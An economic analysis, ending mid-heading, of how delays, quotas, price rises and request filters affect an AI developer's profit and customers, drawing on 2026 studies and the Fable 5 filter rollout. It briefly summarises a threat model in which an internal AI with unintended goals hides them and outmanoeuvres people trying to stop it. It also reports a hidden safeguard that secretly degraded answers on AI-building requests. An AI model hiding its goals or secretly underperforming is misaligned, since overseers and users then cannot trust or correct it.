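A safety limit may reduce the developer's profit in later months as well as this one. By the time the developer lifts the limit, rivals may have matched its model and some of its customers may have settled on other services. A limit can also raise later profit if it prevents a costly accident or frees computing power for useful research. Retained profit, R, covers only the current period, so it omits these later effects. Researchers have measured how readily customers switch between AI models, though the evidence is patchy. For the other effects, there are only theoretical models and arguments.

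### What a delay costs

A new model that outperforms its rivals can earn a premium, meaning extra profit, until they catch up. Suppose the premium halves every 13 weeks from the day the model is ready, whether or not the developer has released it. A delay then loses this share of the premium profit:

1 − 2^(−d/h)

where d is the length of the delay and h is the time in which the premium halves, both in weeks. With an h of 13, an eight-week delay loses about 35%, because the weeks it removes are the most profitable ones.

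The loss is far smaller if the delay shifts the whole sales period, so that the developer earns the same profit eight weeks later. It then loses only eight weeks' interest on that profit. Thezvi puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5% a year, which would make the loss about 1.2%.

| Length of delay | Premium halves every 13 weeks | Every 26 weeks | Every 52 weeks | Whole sales period shifts |
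|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 4 weeks | 19% | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 8 weeks | 35% | 19% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 26 weeks | 75% | 50% | 29% | 4% |

If rivals improve through their own research, the premium shrinks over time whether or not the model has been released. Rivals can also catch up by distillation, training on another model's answers, but only once they have access to the model. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that open-source developers can catch up this way in six to 12 months. If the premium shrank at half the normal speed while the model was unreleased, an eight-week delay would cost 19% instead of 35%. A delay that applied to every developer would come closer to moving the whole sales period later.

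A limit on volume costs less than a full delay because the developer still sells something. A single seller with a linear demand curve keeps 75% of its profit when it halves its sales. If the developer is such a seller and halves its sales for the first eight weeks, it loses a quarter of the 35%, or about 9% of the premium profit. If it cuts its sales by 90% in those weeks, it loses 28%.

In June 2026, when the US government was holding back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, published *What Should Be Done*. Ball argued that developers recoup a significant fraction of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competition squeezes margins, so every week of delay takes away part of that short period. Willison (2026) quoted the passage the same day. Ball gives no figures for the training cost, the margins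 or the length of the period, so the 13 weeks used here are only one reading of "few". He also disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which had a financial interest in faster releases.

The training cost is already spent, so it doesn't change how much profit the developer loses from a delay, but it can affect what the developer does next. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and would earn $1.3 billion in premium profit and nothing afterwards. An eight-week delay reduces that profit to about $850 million, which is less than the training cost. Releasing the model is still worthwhile, but a developer that had expected the delay would not have trained it.

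The premium may last longer than Ball suggests. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, has a half-life of six to 12 months. If profit fell at the same rate, an eight-week delay would cost between 10% and 19% of it. But the half-life is an analyst's judgement, and a small remaining benchmark lead may not support much of a price premium. Berjikly, in *Still So Early*, counted an average of 15 days between major releases from the three leading labs, down from 51 days in 2023. At that pace the labs would release three or four models during an eight-week delay, though some might be less capable than the one held back.

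A model can also keep earning revenue after it loses its premium. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) analysed requests made in late 2025 to models whose parameters anyone can download, and found that customers kept using older versions after newer ones came out. If the premium made up 60% of a model's lifetime profit and an eight-week delay did not affect the rest, the delay would cost the developer 21% of the total.

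### Customers who settle elsewhere

A customer who moves to a rival during a limit may stay there after it ends. In the Fable example, halving sales costs $85 million a month, or $255 million over three months. If demand is 10% lower than before when the developer lifts the limit, the developer loses $34 million in the first month. Losses after the limit total $68 million if half of the missing customers return each month, but $340 million if only a tenth do, which is more than the $255 million lost during the limit.

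When switching is difficult, existing customers are less likely to leave while the service is limited. But it is also harder for the developer to win back those who leave, or to attract first-time buyers who chose a rival because the limited model was unavailable. A short limit is therefore less risky for a developer with many established customers than for one still building its customer base.

Customers can leave a provider even when their conversation history and connected software make it harder to switch. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) reports that the US Department of War said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models within months of a dispute over military use of Claude. The department's motive was political,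 but if the figure is right, even a very large organisation can switch quickly. Losing a few customers this way could do lasting damage, since two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

One easily measured switching cost comes from caching. A provider that has stored its processing of a long conversation can charge much less to continue it than a new provider, which must first process the whole history. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compares the charges for sending the same histories to a DeepSeek model that had them cached and a Qwen model that did not. Qwen's charge was about 13 times DeepSeek's for a history of 10,000 tokens and 26 times for 200,000. The cache accounted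 for the whole difference, since Qwen charged 44% to 47% less than DeepSeek when neither had one.

The customer pays this extra charge only once, since the new provider then has a cache too, and the charge is small. At Fable 5.2's list price, processing 200,000 tokens from scratch costs $1.60. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) treats caches as a more serious obstacle to switching, on the grounds that a provider stores more and more of a customer's work as a long task proceeds. That is a conjecture, and the measured charges give it little support. The paper's other example is the work of adapting software to each provider's format for calling outside tools, which seems more likely to create lasting loyalty. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) similarly expects the strongest lock-in where a company has built a product around one model's features. Software that can send each request to any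 of several models weakens this lock-in.

Evidence is mixed on how readily users switch between AI services. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 active users of AI chat assistants and found that they used an average of 2.8 services each, which suggests that individuals switch easily. *State of AI* (2026) studied 100 trillion tokens of usage on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models through one account, and describes groups of early users who stay with a model through later updates. Changing models on OpenRouter is technically easy, so these users may stay mainly because the model suits their task. If a limit keeps a developer from serving such users first, the developer could lose them for a long time, even though they are free to switch.

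None of these studies followed customers whom a developer had turned away, so they can't show how many would return. Thezvi expected Anthropic's growth to recover in the fourth quarter because Anthropic again had the best model with Opus 5.5. If that is right, many customers choose the best model, and most of those a developer lost to a temporary limit would return if its model were good enough.

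### Feedback and investors

A developer that sells less also learns less from its customers. Ball argues that Anthropic could have made Fable's very strict safeguards less obstructive without making them less safe, but only with data from large-scale use. Limited use may also leave some problems hidden. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report the company's warning that it may discover some capabilities only after deployment. However, the first thousand users probably reveal more than the last thousand, so a moderate cut may lose little useful feedback. No one seems to have measured how much later revenue such feedback brings.

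Investors could also react to a limit. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises them to watch whether safeguards slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its best models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could discount the stock because the company has a duty to consider more than shareholders' interests. Neither estimates the size of the discount.

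Morningstar calculates that a $2 trillion valuation would be about 31 times Anthropic's annualised July revenue. Suppose a limit costs the company $1 billion of revenue in one quarter. If investors believe the loss is temporary, the company's value should fall by no more than $1 billion. If they expect the loss to continue and still value the company at 31 times its annual revenue, they reduce their estimate of that revenue by $4 billion and their valuation by $124 billion. A developer therefore has good reason to say when a limit will end, if it can do so credibly.

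### What a small first release can reveal

A limited release can save the developer money if it reveals a serious problem before everyone has the model. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* with one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer releases its AI to everyone or beta tests it with a limited group. A larger group gives the developer a better chance of learning how harmful the AI is. In the second period, the developer releases the AI to everyone or ends the harm by withdrawing it. The developer bears only part of the AI's harm to society.

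Testing is worthwhile for the developer only if the harm it expects to bear from each user is greater than the price that user pays. Otherwise it expects to gain from every user and releases the AI to everyone at once. When testing is worthwhile, the best size for the group depends on the ratio

Λ = expected later gain per user from knowing the harm / expected loss per test user now

with each amount weighted by how much its period matters to the developer. The later gain counts as zero whenever the results would lead the developer to withdraw the AI.

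In an invented example, the AI is worth $10 to each user in each period, the developer charges that much, and both periods count equally. Each user's harm to society is equally likely to be $2 or $38, so it averages $20. A test on a share s of the population reveals the true figure with probability √s, so a test on 4% of people has a 20% chance of success.

| | Developer that bears 10% of the harm | Developer that bears 75% | Regulator that counts all the harm |
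|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per user that it counts | $2 | $15 | $20 |
| Share of people in the first release | 100% | 18% | 4% |
| Decision if the harm is $38 per user | Keeps selling | Withdraws the AI | Withdraws the AI |

Guerreiro and colleagues find the same pattern more generally. A regulator should require tests at a lower level of risk than the developer would, and on fewer people. One reason is that the developer ignores most of the harm to others. It may also be more optimistic than society about the risk. If the regulator cannot observe what the developer believes, requiring tests and then deciding whether to approve the service works better than taxing each sale.

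In this model, a developer that tests voluntarily gives up nothing, because it expects to lose money on every early user. By contrast, a developer that sacrifices profit for safety has profitable early sales, and most of the benefit from limiting them goes to other people.

The model has no rival developers, so a developer that starts small loses neither a premium nor any customers. In the model, withdrawing the AI also ends the harm. If a release is irreversible, the test results come too late to help, and the only sensible choice is between releasing the AI and forbidding it. Guerreiro and colleagues mention Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a real case of beta testing. But a few selected organisations may use a model very differently from the public, so such a release could miss problems that a random sample of users would find.

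### When a rival can release first

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to release an AI model. Quality improves with development time, but at a slowing rate, and a better model is also safer. Later profit is worth less than earlier profit. The firm that releases first gets more than half the market and keeps that share even if its rival later releases a much better model.

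In Qi's numerical example, a single seller would release its model at time 2.40, when further improvement no longer makes up for the delay. The best time for society is 2.64. With two firms, the first to release gets 70% of the market. Qi concludes that both release at 0.38, because each could otherwise gain by releasing just before the other.

The formulas in the paper imply that a firm can earn more by waiting than by releasing at the same time as its rival. If both firms release at time 0.38, they split the market and each earns 0.15, where 1 is the profit from selling a perfect model to the whole market immediately. If one firm instead waited until 2.40, it would earn 0.21 from a 30% share, because its model would be much better. The rival would also earn 0.21, so both firms do better when one leads and the other waits.

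This depends on the second firm using the time to improve its model. If it held back a finished model without improving it, it would earn only 0.07, about half of what it would earn by releasing at the same time as its rival. Qi also leaves out the extra sales the leader would make while its model is the only one available, and so understates the profit lost by waiting. In an extension with staged releases, firms start small to learn about risks, but they shorten the limited stage when the first-mover advantage is larger.

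### Using a model instead of selling it

A developer might earn money from a model it keeps for itself. *How the AI Labs Make Profit* suggests that AI companies could trade on financial markets or develop drugs. Trading firms earn about $200 billion a year, and an advantage in predicting prices is worth more when fewer firms have it. A model could therefore be worth more to one company that kept it than to all the customers who might buy access. The essay's evidence is thin, consisting of rumours of trading at one lab, partnerships with trading firms, and Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, which might help it discover drugs.

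The developer could also use the freed computing to speed up its AI research. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, faster research is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In the Fable example, halving sales frees computing that costs $30 million a month. If the developer keeps paying for that computing, its profit falls by $115 million a month. To make up for this, each month of research on the freed chips would have to add at least $115 million to later profit, almost four dollars for every dollar spent on computing. If research returned that much, the developer should already have been renting more chips for it, unless none were available.

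### Whether a delay prevents a larger loss

Keeping a model in-house could also make the danger worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, by a member of the AI Futures Project (the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario), recommends against such a delay unless the developer also slows development and internal deployment. It warns of a growing "internal-public gap" between the AI that companies use themselves and the AI everyone else can use.

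The argument is that AI that automates research inside a company determines the goals of the systems that follow it. If that AI is pursuing goals its developers did not intend, or serves only a few people, a safety check before the public release of a later system may come too late, because the later system might already be able to hide its goals or outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it. Public deployment shows people what AI can do, gives more of them access to it and gives outside researchers better systems to study. The author tentatively thought that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

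The author also sees reasons to delay public deployment. Delay probably reduces misuse in the near term. It keeps rivals from using the model to speed up their own research, which may be the strongest reason for it. It might also be a step towards slowing development itself. The author guesses that the benefits of public deployment are larger overall, but the argument depends on a forecast of how an AI takeover would happen, and there are no data to test it. If the forecast is right, a developer that limits only its outside sales could lose revenue and increase the risk of a takeover.

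A delay could still be worthwhile if it prevents an expensive accident. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that it might have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model "at significant expense". Anthropic could also face lawsuits over harm its models cause, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports.

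Suppose the profit in the Fable example is all premium. It starts at $340 million a month, halves every 13 weeks and adds up to about $1.5 billion. An eight-week delay loses about $510 million of that. If an accident would cost the developer $10 billion, the delay is worth the lost profit only if it lowers the chance of an accident by at least five percentage points. If an accident would cost $100 billion, half a percentage point is enough. Both accident costs are invented, and it is even harder to estimate how much a delay lowers the risk.

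A developer that considers only its own losses will undervalue the delay, because it can't lose more than the company is worth, however much harm it does to others. It can also suffer from accidents it did not cause. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Rivals benefit from a lone developer's caution without giving up profit themselves.

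## Which sales a safety limit removes and who bears the loss

Two limits that withhold the same number of tokens can cost a developer very different amounts because they remove different sales. A higher price drives away the customers who value the service least. A quota at the old price also turns away people who would have paid far more. A list of approved customers shuts out everyone else, whatever they would pay. A filter that refuses risky requests leaves most customers unaffected but can make the service useless to a few. The type of limit also affects how much customers lose, which R does not measure.

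### Halving sales by price, quota or list

Suppose serving costs nothing, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and customers stop buying at $80 per million tokens. At the most profitable price, $40, the developer sells 10 trillion tokens a month and makes $400 million, and customers get a surplus of $200 million. The developer then halves its sales.

| How the developer halves its sales | Price per million | Profit ($ million) | Consumer surplus ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
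|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $40 | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Higher price | $60 | 300 (75%) | 50 (25%) | 350 |
| Random quota at the old price | $40 | 200 (50%) | 100 (50%) | 300 |
| List of the customers who value it most | $40 | 200 (50%) | 150 (75%) | 350 |
| List of the buyers who value it least | $40 | 200 (50%) | 50 (25%) | 250 |

Under the random quota, a lottery picks which half of the tokens customers still get. Some tokens go to people who value them at $41 while others who would have paid $79 get none, so the total is lower than with a higher price. The higher price and the first list serve the same customers. The only difference is that when the price is $60, those customers pay the developer an extra $20 per million tokens, or $100 million in total.

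A usage cap on each customer can preserve more surplus than a lottery. If all customers are alike and each may use half as much as before, each drops its least valuable requests and keeps 75% of its surplus. Real customers differ, so a uniform cap harms the heaviest users most and doesn't affect some light users. A company in the middle of one large job may also be unable to drop half of it.

Whether a developer with a customer list can recover some profit by charging approved customers more depends on how it chose them. Suppose it approves customers for safety reasons unrelated to what they would pay, so that half of the demand at every price disappears. At $40 it sells five trillion tokens and makes $200 million. At $60 it would sell only 2.5 trillion and make $150 million. The best price is still $40, and R equals f even though the developer has no rivals. Only a developer that can keep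 the customers who pay most can get the 75% in the straight-line formula.

In June 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both Mythos 5, which it sold only to selected organisations, and Fable 5, the public version of the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic would have struggled to charge much more for Mythos 5, since those organisations could have used Fable 5 for everything its safeguards allowed.

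### A small cut costs customers more than the developer

If the developer in the zero-cost example raises its price to $44, it sells 10% less. Its profit falls by $4 million (1%) and consumer surplus falls by $38 million (19%), so customers lose more than nine times as much as the developer.

Most of the customers' loss goes to the developer. Customers pay $36 million more for the nine trillion tokens they still buy, and lose another $2 million of surplus on the trillion they no longer buy. The extra $36 million nearly makes up for the $40 million the developer used to earn on that trillion.

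If demand is linear and the developer cuts sales by raising the price, customers keep f² of their surplus, where f is the fraction of sales that remains. The smaller the cut, the larger the customers' share of the total loss. A 1% cut costs customers about 100 times as much as it costs the developer, and a 50% cut costs them one and a half times as much. The developer loses more than customers only if the cut exceeds two thirds.

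A random 10% quota would cost the developer $40 million and customers $20 million, for a total loss of $60 million, compared with $42 million for a price rise. Customers as a group would prefer the quota despite the larger total loss, while the developer would much prefer the price rise. A developer that announces a price rise as a safety measure is therefore choosing the method that best protects its profit.

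### The argument that AI firms already sell too little

The developer loses almost no profit by withholding the first million tokens, because its profit curve is flat at the top. But some customer valued those tokens at $40 and serving them would have cost nothing, so the total loss is $40. In the example, every token up to 20 trillion a month is worth more to someone than it costs to produce, but a profit-maximising seller provides only half that amount.

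Lehr and Restrepo base their advice to AI firms on this gap. Their rule sets the margin at M/ε, where M falls when a firm values wide access and rises when it wants to protect jobs, though the second effect fades as workers move to other occupations. Concern about inequality can raise or lower M, since AI may compete with poor workers or with rich ones.

To measure how much each motive matters, one study takes 525 occupations from US census survey data and assumes an AI can do the work of each at half the cost. It then calculates the markup a firm would add to its serving cost.

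| What the firm cares about | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | About 32% | 50% |
| Profit and economic efficiency | About 15% | 20% |
| Profit and job stability | Above 32%, most of all for low-paid work | 50% |
| All of these, plus inequality | 33% for the lowest-paid work, 15% for the best-paid | 20% |
| A planner with no profit motive but the same social aims | 7% for the lowest-paid work, under 1% for the best-paid | None |

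The planner charges less than any of the firms, including those with social aims. Concern about inequality affects the planner's price surprisingly little. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid workers in America, but many live with someone who earns more, and the average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income. Keeping cashiers' wages up is therefore a bad way to help the poorest households, many of which have no wages. When an AI replaces highly paid work, concern about inequality is a reason to charge less.

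Economists who study taxes on automation usually start from a market that works well, where a small tax does little damage. Lehr and Restrepo start from one where a powerful seller has already restricted supply, so any further restriction, by tax or by the firm itself, does substantial damage straight away. The $38 million loss from a 10% cut is the same point in miniature. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, though the advice to charge less is hardly a favour to the company's shareholders.)

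The exercise leaves out catastrophic risk, which is the main reason for a safety limit. The risk can be added back in the way textbooks treat pollution. Suppose each million tokens imposes an expected harm of h dollars on people other than the buyer and seller. Society does best when the price equals the serving cost plus h. A seller that charges $40 per million tokens when serving is free has in effect already imposed a $40 tax. If h is $20, the seller should sell 15 trillion tokens, 50% more than it does, even though they are dangerous. If h is $60, it should halve its sales. Adding h to Lehr and Restrepo's rule for a firm that weighs profit and efficiency gives the same threshold. The firm should sell less than the profit-maximising volume only if the harm per unit is larger than its margin at that volume.

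At 10 trillion tokens a month, a harm of $40 per million tokens is $4.8 billion a year. A 1% yearly chance of a $480 billion disaster would produce the same expected harm, if the chance is proportional to sales. People who disagree about whether a developer with market power should limit its volume may disagree only about whether the risk is above or below a figure like this.

Competition lowers the threshold because it shrinks the margin between price and cost. Lehr and Restrepo find something similar for job losses. When several AI firms compete, prices are already close to cost, so wider access adds little and the other concerns matter more. But a developer with close rivals also loses the most profit by limiting sales alone.

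### Why flat fees break the price model

The analysis so far assumes that each token sold brings in revenue. Under a flat monthly fee, the developer loses revenue from withholding a token only if the subscriber cancels or moves to a cheaper plan.

Suppose a plan costs $20 a month, and each subscriber's requests range evenly from very valuable to worthless. A cap that halves each subscriber's usage removes the less valuable half of their requests, which accounts for a quarter of the total value. A subscriber who got $40 of value now gets $30 and still pays $20, so their surplus falls from $20 to $10 and the developer loses nothing. Only subscribers who valued the plan at less than about $26.67 cancel, because they now get less than $20 of value.

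The developer also spends less on serving. If it used to spend $6 a month serving each subscriber and now spends $3, its monthly profit per remaining subscriber rises from $14 to $17, so it could lose up to 17% of its subscribers and still make as much as before. It could therefore cut its volume by more than half without losing any profit, at least until rivals offer a more generous plan at the same price.

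Subscription plans have usage limits even when nobody is worried about safety. Bergemann and colleagues model AI plans as a menu of token budgets, and find that the most profitable menu gives most customers smaller budgets than would be efficient. The textbook reason is that a generous cheap plan would tempt heavy users away from the expensive one. Tightening the cheap plan might therefore raise revenue, if enough customers upgrade. Because limits can serve this commercial purpose, an outsider can't infer caution from a low one.

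Some plans combine the two kinds of pricing. At launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks, then charge for it through usage credits until the company had more computing capacity. Once a subscriber pays credits for each extra token, the ordinary price formulas apply again to those tokens.

### Confining the cost to a few requests

The usual objection to expensive safeguards, that a less careful rival will undercut any developer that pays for them, is weaker if the developer needs them for only a small share of requests. For example, the developer could send the most dangerous tasks to a slower model that people have checked far more thoroughly, and handle all other requests as usual.

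Suppose the safeguard makes a request 100 times as expensive to serve. In the Fable example, serving costs $6 per million tokens and the price is $40. If prices stay the same, applying the safeguard to 0.1% of usage raises the total serving cost by about 10% and reduces profit by 1.7%. Applying it to 1% of usage doubles the serving cost and reduces profit by 17%, and applying it to 5% reduces profit by 87%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how precisely the developer can identify the dangerous requests.

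It is hard to block only dangerous requests when they are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of the dangerous requests but also stops 1% of the harmless ones. The filter then stops only about 1% of all requests, but about 99 out of every 100 it stops are harmless. The developer can loosen the filter to stop fewer harmless requests, but it will then miss more dangerous ones.

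#### What Fable 5's filters stopped

Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a real example, though its safeguard is cheaper than a limit on volume. Separate AI systems flag requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and an older, weaker model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers them instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw it on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

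Even 5% is well above 1%, but diverting a request to a weaker model costs the developer much less than losing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* reports that Opus 4.8 costs half as much as Fable 5. If 5% of tokens moved to Opus 4.8 and customers paid its price for them, revenue from those customers would fall by 2.5%.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched with almost all biology requests blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general release by weeks or months. The crude filter let Anthropic sell to everyone else in the meantime. Waiting would probably have cost it far more than the lost biology sales. If a new model's premium halves every 13 weeks, an eight-week delay loses 35% of it.

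#### Who lost the use of the model

Some users can lose all access to the stronger model even when the average loss is low. If 5% of requests go to a weaker model, every customer may have one request in 20 rerouted, or one customer in 20 may have every request rerouted. Most customers will stay in the first case, but in the second, the affected customers have little reason to stay, and the developer loses their harmless business too if they leave. If these customers also sent another 5% of tokens on unrelated subjects, and all of them left, revenue would fall by 10% instead of 2.5%.

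Fable 5 was closer to the second case. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Mint describes a user who asked about mitochondria and was refused, and an immunologist, Derya Unutmaz, who could not get an answer even to "hello". Unutmaz suspected that the biology in his chat history was the cause.

The filter also removed some sales that may be among the most valuable, including the kind of advice to a drug company that Dario Amodei thought could be worth tens of millions of dollars. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology filter and cut its interventions by about 85% in testing, which helped people with questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. But the filter still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology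 research or drug development. The revised filter therefore keeps the student as a customer and loses the drug company, whereas a higher price would have done the opposite.

Benchmark scores also fell, which can matter to customers who choose a model by its ranking. Vals AI published one set of results that included the weaker model's answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the score on graduate-level science questions was 93% in the first set and 56% in the second, which moved the model from second place to 94th. On a test of long tasks, the completion rate was 22.8% where Fable 5 handled the task itself and 17.6% where the filters intervened, although those tasks may also have been harder. Some loss remained in September. Kelly reports in a post for the company Waxell that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on a coding test, while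 the same model with the looser safeguards for approved customers scored 60.9%.

#### How customers reacted

AI researchers, at least, reacted fiercely. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that the guardrail had met with "uniform disdain". Much of the anger was about a different safeguard, which made Fable 5 give worse answers to requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the visible filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's principles, and called the hidden safeguard the damaging part. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic soon agreed to show users when the hidden safeguard applied. Because that part of the backlash was about secrecy, Anthropic could respond to it without allowing any more requests.

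There is less evidence that the filters drove customers away. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some sessions stopped mid-task, a serious fault in a model that people pay to work alone for hours. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, though he has a business interest in customers using several models (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

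Spending data do not show businesses leaving Anthropic in large numbers. *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, by the payments company Ramp, found that 43.5% of the American businesses whose AI spending it tracks paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. Fable 5 did less well, reaching 11% of companies' Anthropic spending within two months and then stalling, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026). The model's high price could explain the stall as easily as its filters could, and a temporary suspension had also interrupted sales. Customers who gave up on Fable 5 could also move to a cheaper Claude model, such as Opus 5, whose cybersecurity filter intervenes less often, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic would then lose only part of the revenue from those customers.

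#### How close the filters came to 1%

Anthropic hasn't published a new overall share of affected sessions since launch, but it can be roughly estimated. The August change cut biology interventions by about 85%, and Axios reports that some users of Fable 5.1 would see roughly 60% fewer for cybersecurity. If the original 5% was split evenly between biology and cybersecurity, and both reductions applied to everyone, the total would fall to about 1.4%. Fable 5.2 has since reduced unnecessary blocks further, so the share may now be below 1%. The claim that safeguards can be confined to under 1% of tasks looks plausible for misuse in a few known fields, after several months of work and with professional biologists still mostly excluded.

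For misuse of that kind, a filter is much better value than a general cut in volume. In the zero-cost example, a filter that loses 5% of sales outright costs the developer $20 million a month. Halving sales through a higher price costs $100 million a month and removes hardly any attackers if they are willing to pay more than ordinary customers. But if the danger is an unknown flaw or many copies acting together, blocking a small set of requests won't remove it, and the developer has to limit total volume instead.

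Anthropic now invites teams whose legitimate work its safety filters affect to apply for verification in cybersecurity or the life sciences, and it adjusts the safeguards for those it approves. Large drug companies can presumably prove who they are and spend enough to justify vetting. A student or unaffiliated researcher has less proof to offer and would have spent less. The developer loses almost no money by turning such people away, so it has little commercial reason to approve more of them.

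## How strongly AI customers respond to price

The formulas for retained profit depend on the price elasticity, ε, and the examples so far have assumed a value for it. Estimates from real AI sales range from about 0.05 to 1.9. At the lowest estimate, a developer could always earn more by raising its price and selling less, while at the highest, its most profitable price would be about twice its serving cost. The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things.

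Nearly all the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a multi-model service that publishes each model's price and daily usage. Some figures aren't based on customer data. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), for example, gives an elasticity of 1.42 from a simulation in which the price halves, so the figure depends on the simulation's assumptions.

### Separating price from quality

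The lowest estimate comes from *State of AI*, which plots each model's price on OpenRouter against its total usage. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. But the cheaper models were often worse, so the comparison mixes the effect of price with the effect of quality. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet customers used it about one and a half times as much. *State of AI* does not claim that the prices caused the differences in usage.

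*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing companies that sell the same model. Anyone with enough chips can host an open-source model, and by December 2025, 14 such models had at least ten hosts each. Hosts of the same model often charge very different prices. The data contain 32,539 observations, each covering one host's sales of one model on one day. The analysis adjusts for differences in speed, the wait for the first token and how much text the host accepts at once.

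When Demirer and colleagues compare all models and hosts on the same day, the elasticity is 0.55. When they compare only hosts of the same model, it rises to 1.08, so ignoring differences in quality between models understates the response to price by about half. Their preferred estimate, which also accounts for each host's usual sales of each model and for daily changes in a model's popularity, is 1.11. With a standard error of 0.22, the data are consistent with elasticities from about 0.7 to 1.5.

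Quality also complicates comparisons over time, because customers often respond to lower prices by choosing a better model. During 2025 the price of a given level of ability fell steeply, but the average price of input tokens on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 on an ability index in January and 0.44 by the end of the year. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026), describes firms as upgrading when prices fall, in a passage quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. The paper's abstract gives no elasticity.

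### One seller's customers and the whole market

The figure of 1.11 measures how customers move between hosts of one open-source model. A customer who changes host still buys AI, so total AI usage must respond less than this to a general price change. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that, in the short run, AI shows the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount used. For AI computing, the paradox would require a market elasticity above 1.

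The profit one developer gives up by limiting volume depends on the firm elasticity, which should lie between these two. Customers of a closed model such as Claude can't buy it from a cheaper host, because the hosts all charge nearly the same price. They can switch to GPT or Gemini, but those are less similar to Claude than different hosts' copies of an open model are to each other. Demirer and colleagues could not apply their method to closed models because their prices hardly vary. Weighted by usage, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open models. The paper also uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but its elasticities come only from OpenRouter.

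Even for the hosts, an elasticity of 1.11 looks low. A seller facing it would maximise profit at a 90% margin, which is hard to believe for a company competing with a dozen others to host the same free model. Customers probably don't check prices every day, so a host that stayed expensive for months would lose more sales than the daily data suggest. The estimate could also be too high, because OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from customers.

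*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student study at New York University, includes closed models and follows 53 models for 27 weeks, ending in February 2026. Each model's price barely changed in that time, so Lisk sorted each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value groups and used the average price customers paid for each group. This average changes more, but it can fall simply because customers switch to a cheaper model within the group. To reduce this problem, Lisk used only the part of the average price that could be predicted from the number and quality of other models.

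The method also requires an assumption about how much customers might have bought but did not, because nobody observes this. Lisk assumed that the whole market was twice the observed usage and got an elasticity of 0.78. With a market of 1.5 times the observed usage, the elasticity is 1.10. At 2.5 times it is 1.21, though the other results become unstable, and at three times the model breaks down and implies that customers buy more when the price rises. Whether elasticity is above or below 1, and so whether a most profitable price exists, therefore depends on whether the market is assumed to be 1.5 or 2 times the observed usage. Lisk treats the exact elasticity as suggestive.

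### Where customers go

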